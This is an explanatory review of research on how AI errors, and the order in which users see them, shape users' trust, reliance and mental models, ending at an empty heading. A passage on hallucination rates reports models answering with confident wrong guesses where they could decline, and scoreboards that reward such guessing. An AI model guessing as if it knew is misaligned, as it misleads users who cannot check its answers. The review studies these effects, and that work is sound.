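# How wrong AI answers and misleading explanations distort what users believe, and how early errors shape later trust

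## What an AI's errors can make a user believe

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system form beliefs about the subjects they ask about and about the system itself. A wrong answer or a misleading explanation can distort both. Psychologists studied part of this problem before chatbots existed, using statistical formulas that made forecasts. Later researchers studied it in large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots.

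Suppose an engineering student asks a chatbot whether a particular bar in a truss, a frame of straight bars such as the side of a railway bridge, carries any force. The bar carries none, because it meets two other bars at a joint with no load on it, and since those two lie in a straight line, nothing at the joint could balance a sideways pull from the first. The chatbot answers that the bar does carry force because every bar in a truss takes a share of the load, which sounds sensible but is false. A student who accepts this explanation has learned a wrong rule that will produce wrong answers on other trusses, and has probably also decided that the chatbot is good at statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. If a lecturer later marks the answer wrong, the student may become too distrustful and stop using the chatbot even for the calculations it gets right.

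Real models are uneven in this way. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested thirteen language models on 200 statics tasks. All thirteen correctly calculated the force along a single bar in one task, but only seven solved a task that asked which bars carry no force. Two students who started with different questions could therefore form opposite opinions of the same model. Neither opinion would safely apply to another product, since the models released in July 2026 alone ranged from 64.5% to 95.5% correct. The models that were best at solving problems were also not always the most reliable at assessing a student's work, so a student who sees a chatbot solve problems well has limited grounds for trusting it to mark homework.

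### Terms

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, including what it does well, where it fails and why. For example, "good at calculating forces, but unreliable at spotting bars that carry none" is a better mental model of an AI than the cruder "good at statics".

*Trust* is a user's stated willingness to depend on a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how far the user's decisions follow the AI's advice. A user who reports little trust in a chatbot may still copy its answer because the work is due in an hour. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. *Calibrated trust* matches how often the system is right on the kind of task at hand, so it may be high for one task and low for another.

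Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, reviewed the literature on decisions that people make with a language model's help and identified trust, reliance and the user's mental model as significant influences. They describe a repeating cycle in which the AI suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the outcome teaches the person when to trust the AI. Much of the trouble arises in that last step, because feedback can come late. In a laboratory, the experimenter can show the right answer after every trial, but the student with the truss may get no feedback until the exam.

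An *order effect* is a difference in judgement caused only by the order in which people saw the same evidence. In a *primacy effect*, the early evidence has more influence, and in a *recency effect*, the late evidence does.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known early experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes. Decades of research had shown that simple statistical formulas usually forecast better than people do, and that people often prefer the human forecaster anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues named this preference *algorithm aversion* and looked for a cause.

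In their first study, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used application files to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another group saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

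In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Two of these studies used a task in which US states were ranked by airline passengers. Yet the model was more accurate every time. Human forecasters made 15% to 29% more error than the model when forecasting about students and 90% to 97% more on the airline task. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both forecasters were still among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better.

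The confidence ratings may explain this. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched it forecast. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people with no practice and 2.47 among those who had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's, but this difference could be due to chance.

The weakest result came from the smaller airline study, with 410 people, where the drop among those who had seen the model outperform human forecasts could have been chance. A repeat with 1,036 people found the drop clearly. The experiments are limited as evidence about modern chatbots. The admissions model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average, so people saw it make frequent, visible errors, not the rare slips of a system that is nearly always right. Dietvorst and colleagues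 also did not vary whether the worst errors came early or late.

A later criticism is that people may be reacting to novelty more than to machines. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people in total. In the first, participants read about a college that had tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that human officers were the conventional choice and had been used for ten years and across 85% of the field. Others read the same about algorithms.

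When humans were the convention, participants rated the algorithm's mistake at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the identical human mistake at 4.23. When algorithms were the convention, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. Participants even turned against the erring human when asked which option the state should prefer in future, once algorithms were the convention. Participants were judging a story and had not used either option, and in the first study some bias against the algorithm remained. But their judgements suggest that the 2015 result depends partly on what people regard as normal, which has been changing.

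### Why first encounters mislead

Even an unbiased user can get the wrong impression from a short trial. Suppose a chatbot is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, so one wrong answer doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong. The chance that ten answers in a row are all right is 0.97^10, or about 0.74. Of every hundred new users, then, about 74 see no error in their first ten answers and 26 see at least one, including three or four who see two or more.

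Suppose a hundred people each ask ten questions of a chatbot that is right 97% of the time. Some will see no errors and others will see accuracy of 90% or lower, but none will see 97%, because ten answers cannot produce that figure. Ten correct answers in a row are also weaker evidence of high accuracy than they seem, since a chatbot that is right only 90% of the time would still give them to 35% of its users. With the 97% chatbot, a user has to ask 23 questions before they are more likely than not to have seen an error.

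Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but real errors cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. A user who sees one right answer and concludes that the model can do the task will therefore sometimes be wrong.

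Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had already failed, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception.

A made-up case shows how such clustering affects first impressions. The chatbot's overall accuracy is still 97%, but one user in ten asks only about pictures, where it fails 21% of the time, while the other nine ask only about text, where it fails 1% of the time. After ten questions, 90% of the text users have seen no error, compared with 9% of the picture users. Both groups may judge the chatbot accurately on their own kind of question, but they would be badly wrong if they applied that judgment to the other kind.

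Smaller differences in accuracy between tasks also affect how reliable a model looks to users. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting scored 94.2% on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 85.6% on questions about whether objects lie within a set distance. If errors within each type were independent, 55% of users who asked ten relation questions would see no errors, compared with 21% of users who asked ten distance questions. People answered only 71.3% of the distance questions correctly, so many users would struggle to notice the model's errors.

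### Guessing and declining

Models can also decline to answer factual questions, and they differ enormously in how often they do. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, compiled 6,000 questions across 42 topics to measure this. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

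The rates for autumn 2026 vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

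The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are false. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to about one in nine of the rest, which makes roughly 5 wrong answers and 37 refusals per hundred questions. For Opus 5.5, the firm's overall score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, implies about 65 right, 17 wrong and 17 declined. Opus 5.5 therefore gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

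Opus 5.5 answers about 83 questions in a hundred and Carbon about 63, so to someone who cannot check the answers, Opus 5.5 seems to know far more than it does. That person can see when a model refuses to answer but cannot tell a wrong guess from a right answer. Developers' own scoreboards have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most of them rank models by accuracy alone, so a model that guesses ranks above one that admits uncertainty.

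### How a user might update

The order in which a user sees right and wrong answers may matter, depending on how the user learns. For example, two users might each see ten outputs that include two errors, with one user seeing both errors at the start and the other seeing them at the end.

A user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, reaches the same estimate of an AI's accuracy whether its errors come early or late, because the estimate depends only on how many answers were right and wrong. If the user starts by treating every possible accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, statisticians write that starting point as Beta(1,1). Each right answer adds one to the first number, and each wrong answer adds one to the second. The user's estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Eight right answers and two wrong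 ones, in any order, give Beta(9,3) and an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75.

Suppose a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy starts at 0.5 and moves 30% of the way towards each new result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If two errors come first, the estimate drops to 0.35 and then 0.245, and eight right answers then raise it to about 0.96. If the errors come last, it rises to 0.97 and then falls to 0.68 and 0.48. This is a large recency effect, in which the tenth result has about 25 times the weight of the first.

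A primacy effect, in which early results dominate, occurs when a user's steps shrink faster than the Bayesian user's. The Bayesian user moves a third of the way at the first result, a quarter at the second and a twelfth at the tenth, which gives all ten results equal weight. A user who instead moves 50% of the way at the first result, 25% at the second, 12.5% at the third and so on has nearly stopped learning by the sixth, when the step is less than 2%.

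| How far each result moves the estimate | Errors first | Errors last |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian: 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 ... 1/12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30% every time | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5% ... halving each time | 0.37 | 0.85 |

Experiments that vary when the errors arrive can test which of these comes closest to real people. A recency effect can be reasonable. The Bayesian sum assumes that the system's accuracy stays fixed, but a company may replace the model behind a chatbot from one month to the next, and old results then deserve less weight.

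Order can also matter to a perfectly Bayesian user who is free to leave. After two errors at the start, the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is 0.25. A user who then gives up never sees the eight right answers that would have raised it to 0.75. If the errors come last, the user has received eight right answers and reached an estimate of 0.90 before seeing the first error.

Under all of these rules, an error lowers trust only if the user notices it. If both errors pass for right answers, the Bayesian user counts ten successes and arrives at 11/12, or 0.92, while the user with the 30% steps arrives at 0.99. Likewise, the engineering student who accepts the false rule about trusses doesn't notice the error, and will think better of the chatbot for having explained the rule.

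## Seeing an AI's strengths or weaknesses first: the kitchen-video experiment

Dietvorst and colleagues left open whether the timing of a system's errors matters. In 2021, Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, using a working AI that recognised some things well and others badly. Anchoring bias is the tendency to hold on to a first impression after later evidence should have changed it.

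The AI tool searched videos of people cooking. A user chose an action, an object and a place from three menus (for example, washing, carrot and sink), and the tool sorted 30 videos by whether it had detected that activity. University students used it to decide whether kitchen staff were obeying nine rules. One rule allowed staff to cut carrots only on rectangular boards, and another forbade them to use pineapple on more than three days a week. The tool was good at detecting carrots but bad at detecting pineapples.

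Four "strong" rules depended on things the tool detected reliably, and four "weak" rules depended on things it missed or misidentified. A ninth rule, about washing hands on arrival, sat in the middle of the list as an attention check. About half the students had the strong rules at the top of the list, and the rest had the weak ones. People in pilot tests had worked down the list from the top, so the order set the students' first impression of the tool.

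About half the students in each group also saw explanations. When they opened a video, the tool marked the segments it based its answer on, listed the three most likely activities in each segment, and used bars to show its confidence in each action, object and place. The other students saw only the video. Six people failed the attention check, which left 110 in four groups of 26 to 29.

### What the students got right and wrong

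Task error was the share of rules that a student judged wrongly. Students who saw the AI's strengths first made more errors (F(1,106) = 6.55). An F value compares the difference between groups with the spread within each group. In an experiment of this size, a value above about 3.93 would occur less than one time in twenty if order made no difference. The gap was roughly half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), a moderate effect. Explanations made no detectable difference to task error.

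To measure the students' mental models of the tool, Nourani and colleagues asked them how accurately it detected particular items, such as carrots. The students answered on a slider from 0 to 100% and marked their confidence in each estimate as high or low. Those who had seen weaknesses first underestimated the tool on the items it detected well (F = 6.24). They were also less confident in those estimates, although this difference was only just statistically significant (F = 3.94).

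Order made no detectable difference to the estimates for items that the tool detected badly. Nourani and colleagues suspect that many of the tool's mistakes were hard to see. A student could spot a video wrongly listed under pineapple by watching it, but to find a pineapple the tool had missed, the student had to search the other list, which was usually longer. The scoring also didn't count missed items, because it compared each estimate with the share of the tool's positive detections that were correct.

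In another test, students saw an activity with four still images and predicted which images the tool would count as a match, making twelve predictions in all. Students with explanations got 59.9% right and students without them got 60.1%. Both groups averaged about seven out of twelve, while tossing a coin would average six.

Explanations nevertheless made students more confident in these predictions (F = 4.12). The rise was clear only among those who had seen weaknesses first. Among students without explanations, those who had seen strengths first were more confident. Students with explanations made fewer searches per rule and judged the rules about as well as students without them.

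Students who saw the tool's strengths first therefore judged those strengths more accurately but made worse decisions. These results are compatible if students generalised too far. A student who has repeatedly watched the tool find carrots is right to rate it highly on carrots, but may then accept its count of pineapple days without watching enough videos to check it.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a tool is right on four rules out of eight, and a student who ignores it and watches the videos judges 75% of rules correctly. That student gets six right on average, while one who always follows the tool gets four. If the tool were right on seven rules, following it would be better. Half of the eight main rules in the experiment were meant to expose the tool's weaknesses, so suspicion helped more than it would with a tool that is usually right.

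### Was it automation bias?

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra errors to *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. They inferred this from the errors and from students' reports of how much they had used the explanations. Students who first saw the AI's strengths reported using the explanations more (F(1,156) = 4.76).

The evidence from reported use is weak. Only 54 students had explanations, and each rated three kinds. The 156 in the brackets is consistent with an analysis that treated the 162 ratings as independent, but ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the result is weaker than it looks. Explanations also cannot account for errors among the 56 students who never saw any, and the effect of order on errors did not detectably depend on whether students had explanations.

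Tiredness could also have caused the extra errors. Students who saw strengths first reached the difficult rules late in a roughly 20-minute task, when they may have wanted to finish, while the other group reached them fresh. Giving both groups the same set of rules at the end would have separated the effect of a lasting impression from the effect of doing hard work last.

Automation bias is still a plausible explanation for the task errors, but the experiment didn't measure it directly, and the activity logs don't confirm it. Students with a bad first impression might have taken longer or searched differently if they relied more on themselves, but the order in which students saw the AI's strengths and weaknesses had no detectable effect on time or the number of searches.

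### The 2024 repeat

In 2024, Nourani, Hashky and Ragan repeated the kitchen task in a larger study, *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, and analysed data from 376 people. This time, every participant saw explanations. People who saw the tool's strengths first again made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first (F(1,372) = 5.83), but the gap shrank to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Order alone no longer changed how accurately people judged the tool's strengths.

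People who saw strengths first also worked faster. They may have checked less, or they may have hurried through the hard rules at the end. Nourani and colleagues built an approximate measure of agreement with the AI by counting how often a person was right on a strong rule or wrong on a weak one, as someone following the AI would be. They report no effect of order on this measure, so the case for automation bias is no stronger than it was in 2021.

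Nourani and colleagues repeated the experiment mainly to see whether people's existing attitudes changed the effect. Before the task, participants answered questionnaires about their personality, their knowledge of AI and their feelings towards it. A clustering program then grouped participants with similar results on 13 scores, most of them from these questionnaires. The researchers labelled one group of 194 people "AI Skeptics" because they reported more fear and anxiety about AI. The other 182, the "AI Optimists", were more accepting of AI and knew more about it.

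Order affected the mental models of sceptics and optimists differently (F(1,372) = 4.35), but its effect on errors did not detectably differ between the two groups. Among people who saw strengths first, sceptics tended to underestimate those strengths more than optimists did, though a direct comparison was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A good first impression may have less effect on people who are already distrustful, but this is weak evidence for designing different introductions for different people.

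The sceptics' fear of AI also fell after the session. Some of that fall may be a statistical artefact, because people selected partly for high scores tend to score closer to average the next time.

### Experts and novices

Knowledge of the subject made a much larger difference in an earlier experiment. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) analysed results from 111 people who had reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly from an AI, and a highlighted region as the explanation. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

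The 56 novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders, and order made no detectable difference to their trust. They probably could not tell whether a butterfly was named correctly. The other 55 participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and their trust depended heavily on what they saw first.

Part of that difference would appear even without any bias, because Nourani and colleagues averaged eight trust ratings, one taken after every five photographs. If a participant's trust always equaled the share of names that had been right so far, the eight ratings would average 80% with right names first and 17% with wrong names first, although both would finish at 47.5%.

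The estimates people made at the end are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Among participants with entomology training, those who saw correct names first still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who saw wrong names first, which is a primacy effect. Order had no statistically significant effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire at the same point, although the result came close (p = 0.055).

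Participants' written comments were consistent with their accuracy estimates. Of the 28 trained participants who saw correct names first, 21 said their trust began high and then fell. Of the 27 who saw wrong names first, only eight said their trust rose, and 11 expressed strong distrust. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

### Experiments that found little or no order effect

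Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, questioned whether the kitchen result applies when people correct an AI's explanations to improve the AI. The students in the kitchen study chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool. Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 713 people, who had to respond to every item.

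In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 blurred photographs of faces. A box on each photograph supposedly showed where an AI had found the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The AI was fictitious, which let the experimenters control its errors. Overall, 60% of the boxes each participant saw were correct. For one group, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second; for another, it fell from 80% to 40%; and for the rest, it stayed at 60%.

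This design measured reliance more directly than the kitchen study did. Pesenti and colleagues calculated how much each person's final box overlapped with the AI's box, so a large overlap with a wrong box meant the person had accepted bad advice. They also calculated the overlap with the face's true position, which averaged 75% or 76% in all three groups. The groups' ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical too, at 3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

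The order in which people saw the AI's errors had a clear effect only when the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. Overlap with the wrong box was 19% among people who saw the AI improve, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. Seeing many errors early made people slightly less likely to follow bad advice, an effect in the same direction as in the kitchen study.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then heard that it had been updated, and all of them did an identical second session in which it was right 60% of the time, so the difficulty of the final items could not create a difference between groups. Average overlap with the AI's boxes was 63%, 62% and 61%, with no detectable effect of order, and trust ratings did not differ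 either.

People who had started with the worst AI were slightly less accurate at correcting wrong boxes in the second session, reaching 68% overlap with the true position, compared with 70% for those who had started with the best. Pesenti and colleagues caution that this difference may be noise. If it is real, the slight disadvantage from a bad start runs against the kitchen result.

An earlier experiment also found no detectable effect of order on trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images from a simulated face detector. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, fell from 90% to 80% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. People noticed these changes and rated the improving system as having changed for the better, but their final trust did not detectably depend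 on the direction of the change.

Participants who corrected the detector by redrawing its wrong boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked each result right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of fixing an error makes the error easier to remember.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), kept accuracy at 80% in every round instead of changing it, but people still saw trends. The 107 people who checked faces thought the system was getting worse. Another 144, who checked whether it had sorted textbook passages correctly into history and computer science, thought it was getting better. So did 94 students in a repeat that varied the order of the passages. A user's sense that an AI has improved or declined is therefore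 poor evidence that it has.

The follow-up also weakens the result about corrections. Its face experiment combined part of the 2020 data with data from new groups, and correcting the system no longer had a statistically significant effect on trust.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People analysed | What the groups saw first | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, 2020 | 111 | All right or all wrong names | Strong among trained participants, none detected among novices |
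| Kitchen, 2021 | 110 | Four strong or four weak rules | More errors after strengths, strengths underrated after weaknesses |
| Kitchen repeat, 2024 | 376 | Four strong or four weak rules | More errors after strengths, but a smaller gap |
| Faces, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | 153 | 70%, 80% or 90% accuracy | None detected on trust |
| Faces within a session, Pesenti and colleagues | 359 | 40%, 60% or 80% accuracy | Small, on hard photographs with wrong boxes |
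| Faces between sessions, Pesenti and colleagues | 354 | 40%, 60% or 80% accuracy | None detected on agreement or trust |

The strength of the first impression probably explains some of the gap. In the insect study, one group saw only errors for 21 photographs. In the face experiments, every group saw both correct and incorrect answers from the start, so even people who began with a poor detector soon learned that it could be right.

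Checking the AI was also much easier in the face experiments. Participants could usually see where the face was, so they had little need to rely on their opinion of the AI. Judging a kitchen rule could mean watching several videos, and a student's opinion of the tool would affect how many they watched. Order mattered only on difficult photographs, which supports this explanation. The insect study suggests that it holds only up to a point, though, because novices who could barely check the AI showed no order effect either.

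Letting people choose what to look at may strengthen their first impression of an AI. Students in the kitchen experiment who trusted the tool could skip the videos that would have exposed its mistakes, whereas everyone in the face experiments had to respond to each image.

The kitchen design also failed to separate the tool's weaknesses from the difficulty of the work. Pesenti and colleagues put equal numbers of easy and hard photographs in each half of their first experiment, so the work did not get easier as the AI improved. If tiredness or haste caused some of the kitchen errors, this balance would have removed them.

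Chance could also explain the drop in the effect from half a standard deviation in 2021 to a quarter in 2024. With 110 people, a comparison of two orders has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of slightly more than half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When small studies do detect a smaller effect, they tend to overestimate it. A drop like this would be expected if the original estimate was too high.

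Pesenti and colleagues suggest that there was no effect between sessions because people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. This cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the participants in the 2020 face study heard nothing about updates, and that study also detected no effect of order on trust.

First impressions can last longer in other settings. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues with three sessions over six days. Impressions carried over from one session to the next specifically when the system was accurate in only one of the three sessions. None of the experiments in the table isolates a single early or late error, so they cannot show how much one bad answer matters.

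### Controlling what new users see first

The kitchen results led Nourani and colleagues to propose a guided introduction before people use an AI for important decisions. Designers who most want to prevent mistakes could show errors early, while those who want users to appreciate the system's abilities could begin with its strengths. As a compromise, the researchers suggest mostly showing strengths at first, with occasional errors and an explanation of why each one happened.

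In the insect study, Nourani and colleagues similarly recommend telling new users about the system's accuracy and known weaknesses, and showing them examples of both right and wrong answers at the start, so that an unlucky run of answers doesn't determine their opinion of it. Novices would also need someone to point out the errors and explain them. The 2024 study also suggests tailoring the introduction to a user's attitudes, although its participants had to answer 98 questions before they began.

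None of these studies tested such an introduction. The 2024 repeat also weakens the argument for showing strengths first, because people who saw them first still made more errors and no longer understood the tool detectably better. Showing new users a few typical failures early has somewhat better support, at least for tasks where the AI is often wrong and its answers take effort to check.

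## Early errors compared with late errors

The kitchen-video and face-detection experiments changed the order of long runs of good and bad output. Three other teams moved isolated errors to the start or end of a session, and their results conflict.

Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two laboratory experiments in which a prediction algorithm made a substantial error, either when people had just started using it or after they had used it for an extended period. An early error substantially and persistently reduced people's reliance on later predictions. A late error reduced reliance less, and only temporarily. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error had no statistically significant effect.

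Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases. Participants judged each case, saw an algorithm's advice, and then judged the case again. The algorithm performed well overall but made occasional errors, either early or late in the series. Participants also reported how much they trusted the algorithm.

Researchers can measure reliance in each case by asking people for an estimate before and after they see the algorithm's advice. In the team's earlier experiment, *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases. Suppose someone first estimates 24 months, the algorithm advises 36, and the person's final estimate is 33. They have moved 9 of the 12 months towards the advice, so its weight is 0.75. If the weight drops to 0.25 in the case after an error, the person has become less reliant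 on the advice, even if they report the same trust on a questionnaire.

In the 2024 experiment, trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors and also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of a later mistake. Their jail-time experiment supports the claim that trust builds up, since trust in an accurate algorithm rose over the 20 cases.

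In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that trust was lowest after a late error. Their 364 online participants imagined that they were either military operators reporting threats on a battlefield or moderators protecting social media users aged 13 to 17. Each person saw 14 images. For each one, they read the AI's label, said whether they agreed, and then saw the correct label.

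Freel and colleagues used two settings, two levels of error severity and four timings, which made 16 groups of about 23 people each. In one of the four timings, the AI made no errors. In the other three, it mislabeled one of the 14 images, which came first, last or somewhere in between. Every error was a false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless. To choose the severe and minor errors, Freel and colleagues first had 117 other people rate 30 candidate images.

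Participants answered the trust questionnaire once, after the last image. Its twelve statements covered the AI's competence, the risk of using it and even whether it would act in the user's best interest. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Type of error | First image | In between | Last image | No error shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

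Minor errors made no visible difference to trust, wherever they occurred. The lowest average trust score, 2.72, came from people who saw a severe error at the end. Everyone in the last column saw an AI that made no errors, so the 0.14 gap between the two scores there roughly shows how much such averages differ by chance.

### Severe errors at the start and at the end

These averages suggest that a severe error does more harm at the end than at the start, but Freel and colleagues report no direct test of that difference. In pairwise comparisons in the military setting, people who saw a severe error at the end trusted the AI significantly less than people in five of the seven other groups, by 0.74 to 0.91 points. Those five groups had seen either a minor error or no error. The other two had seen a severe error at the start or in between, and only comparisons with them change the timing while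 keeping the severity the same.

The average scores for severe errors at the start and at the end differ by 0.26 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If each average came from about 45 people, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty.

That figure does not account for the number of comparisons. Sixteen groups form 120 possible pairs, and some of those would differ noticeably by chance. Freel and colleagues therefore applied a strict correction. Under it, two groups in the same setting had to differ by about 0.64 points to count as significantly different, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of timing.

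Timing had an effect in the overall analysis (F(3,348) = 6.90), but that analysis included people who saw no error. Without them, the effect was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the tendency for timing to matter more for severe errors was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

The overall tests may also cover fewer people than they appear to. The averages and spread of the scores imply an F value above 10 for the effect of severity across all groups, but the reported value is 4.28. This can happen when statistical software tests an effect within one reference group instead of across everyone. If that happened here, the timing result applies only to severe errors in the military setting.

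Participants' comments partly support both sides. In the social media setting, people who saw a severe error first often said their impression improved as the AI got the later images right. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error first tended to stay wary, and some said later correct answers did not make up for it. So an early severe error can leave a lasting impression, even in the experiment best known for harm from late errors.

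### Trust and reliance

Kim and colleagues measured reliance, while Freel and colleagues measured trust, and this difference may explain part of the conflict. Kahr and colleagues measured both in the same people and found that late errors significantly lowered trust but not reliance. Someone may think less of an algorithm after one mistake and still accept its next suggestion because that suggestion looks sensible.

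Mesters's experiment in *When the AI is wrong* shows a similar split between how people rate an AI and how much they use its advice. In a simulated chemical plant, 197 people estimated what percentage of an image consisted of orange pixels, which stood for a reactive substance. They then saw an AI's recommendation and entered a final estimate. One recommendation in ten was faulty. Mesters expected early errors to do more harm, but people who saw the error late rated the AI as less trustworthy than those who saw it early. The two groups did not detectably differ in how much weight they gave its advice.

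The choice of measure cannot explain everything, because questions about trust do not always make late errors look worse. When Kahr and colleagues asked such questions, their results suggested a smaller loss of trust and a quicker recovery after late errors than after early ones. The evidence on reliance is also weaker than it first appears. Reliance dropped significantly after early errors but not after late ones, which does not prove that the two drops differed. Comparing the sizes of the two drops directly would be a better test.

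### Asking during the session or after it

A questionnaire at the end of a session measures trust sooner after a late error than after an early one. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, people who saw the error first then saw 13 correct labels before the questionnaire, while people who saw it last saw none after it, so the late error's effect had no time to fade.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, trace an older version of this disagreement to how researchers measured trust. One earlier experiment used a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures did more harm. Another added up the changes in trust that people reported during the session and found that early failures did more harm. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this total was misleading too, because it included the whole recovery after an early failure but only part of the recovery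 after a late one.

A hypothetical user shows how large this problem can be. The user rates their trust at 5 on a seven-point scale, lowers it to 3 after an error, and raises it by half a point after each correct answer until it returns to 5. They react to an error the same way whenever it occurs, but over 14 answers, three common ways of measuring trust would still support three different conclusions.

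| Measure | Error on answer 2 | Error on answer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the error | 3 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 ratings | 4.64 | 4.86 |
| Rating after the last answer | 5 | 3 |

Ebinger and colleagues asked 40 participants about their trust eight times during each of three 15-minute drives in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself, but participants might have to take over. In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell at once and then fully recovered, and the timing of the failure made no detectable difference. Participants watched the road more only while the car was failing.

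With only about 20 people in each group, Ebinger and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of timing. Its early failure also came after a practice drive and two full drives, so participants already knew the car fairly well. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had only just started when they encountered the early error, and by that standard both of the failures Ebinger and colleagues compared were late.

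In the study by Freel and colleagues, people who saw a severe error between the first and last images gave an average score of 3.05, about the same as the 2.98 from those who saw it first. If trust recovered slowly with each correct label, the people who saw the error in between should have given lower scores than those who saw it first. This suggests that trust may recover after only a few correct answers, although the averages are too imprecise to be sure.

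The speed of recovery also depends on what researchers ask. In a trivia experiment by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025), participants rated the reliability of each answer and their overall trust in the language model. Trust fell immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. Participants could accept that the model's latest answers were good and still trust it less because of the earlier mistake.

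Freel and colleagues worry that companies could exploit a recency effect by ending sessions with accurate answers so that users forget earlier mistakes. They did not test this. Asking the same users again the next day would show whether a good ending has a lasting effect or only raises scores on a questionnaire given immediately afterward.

### The record before the error

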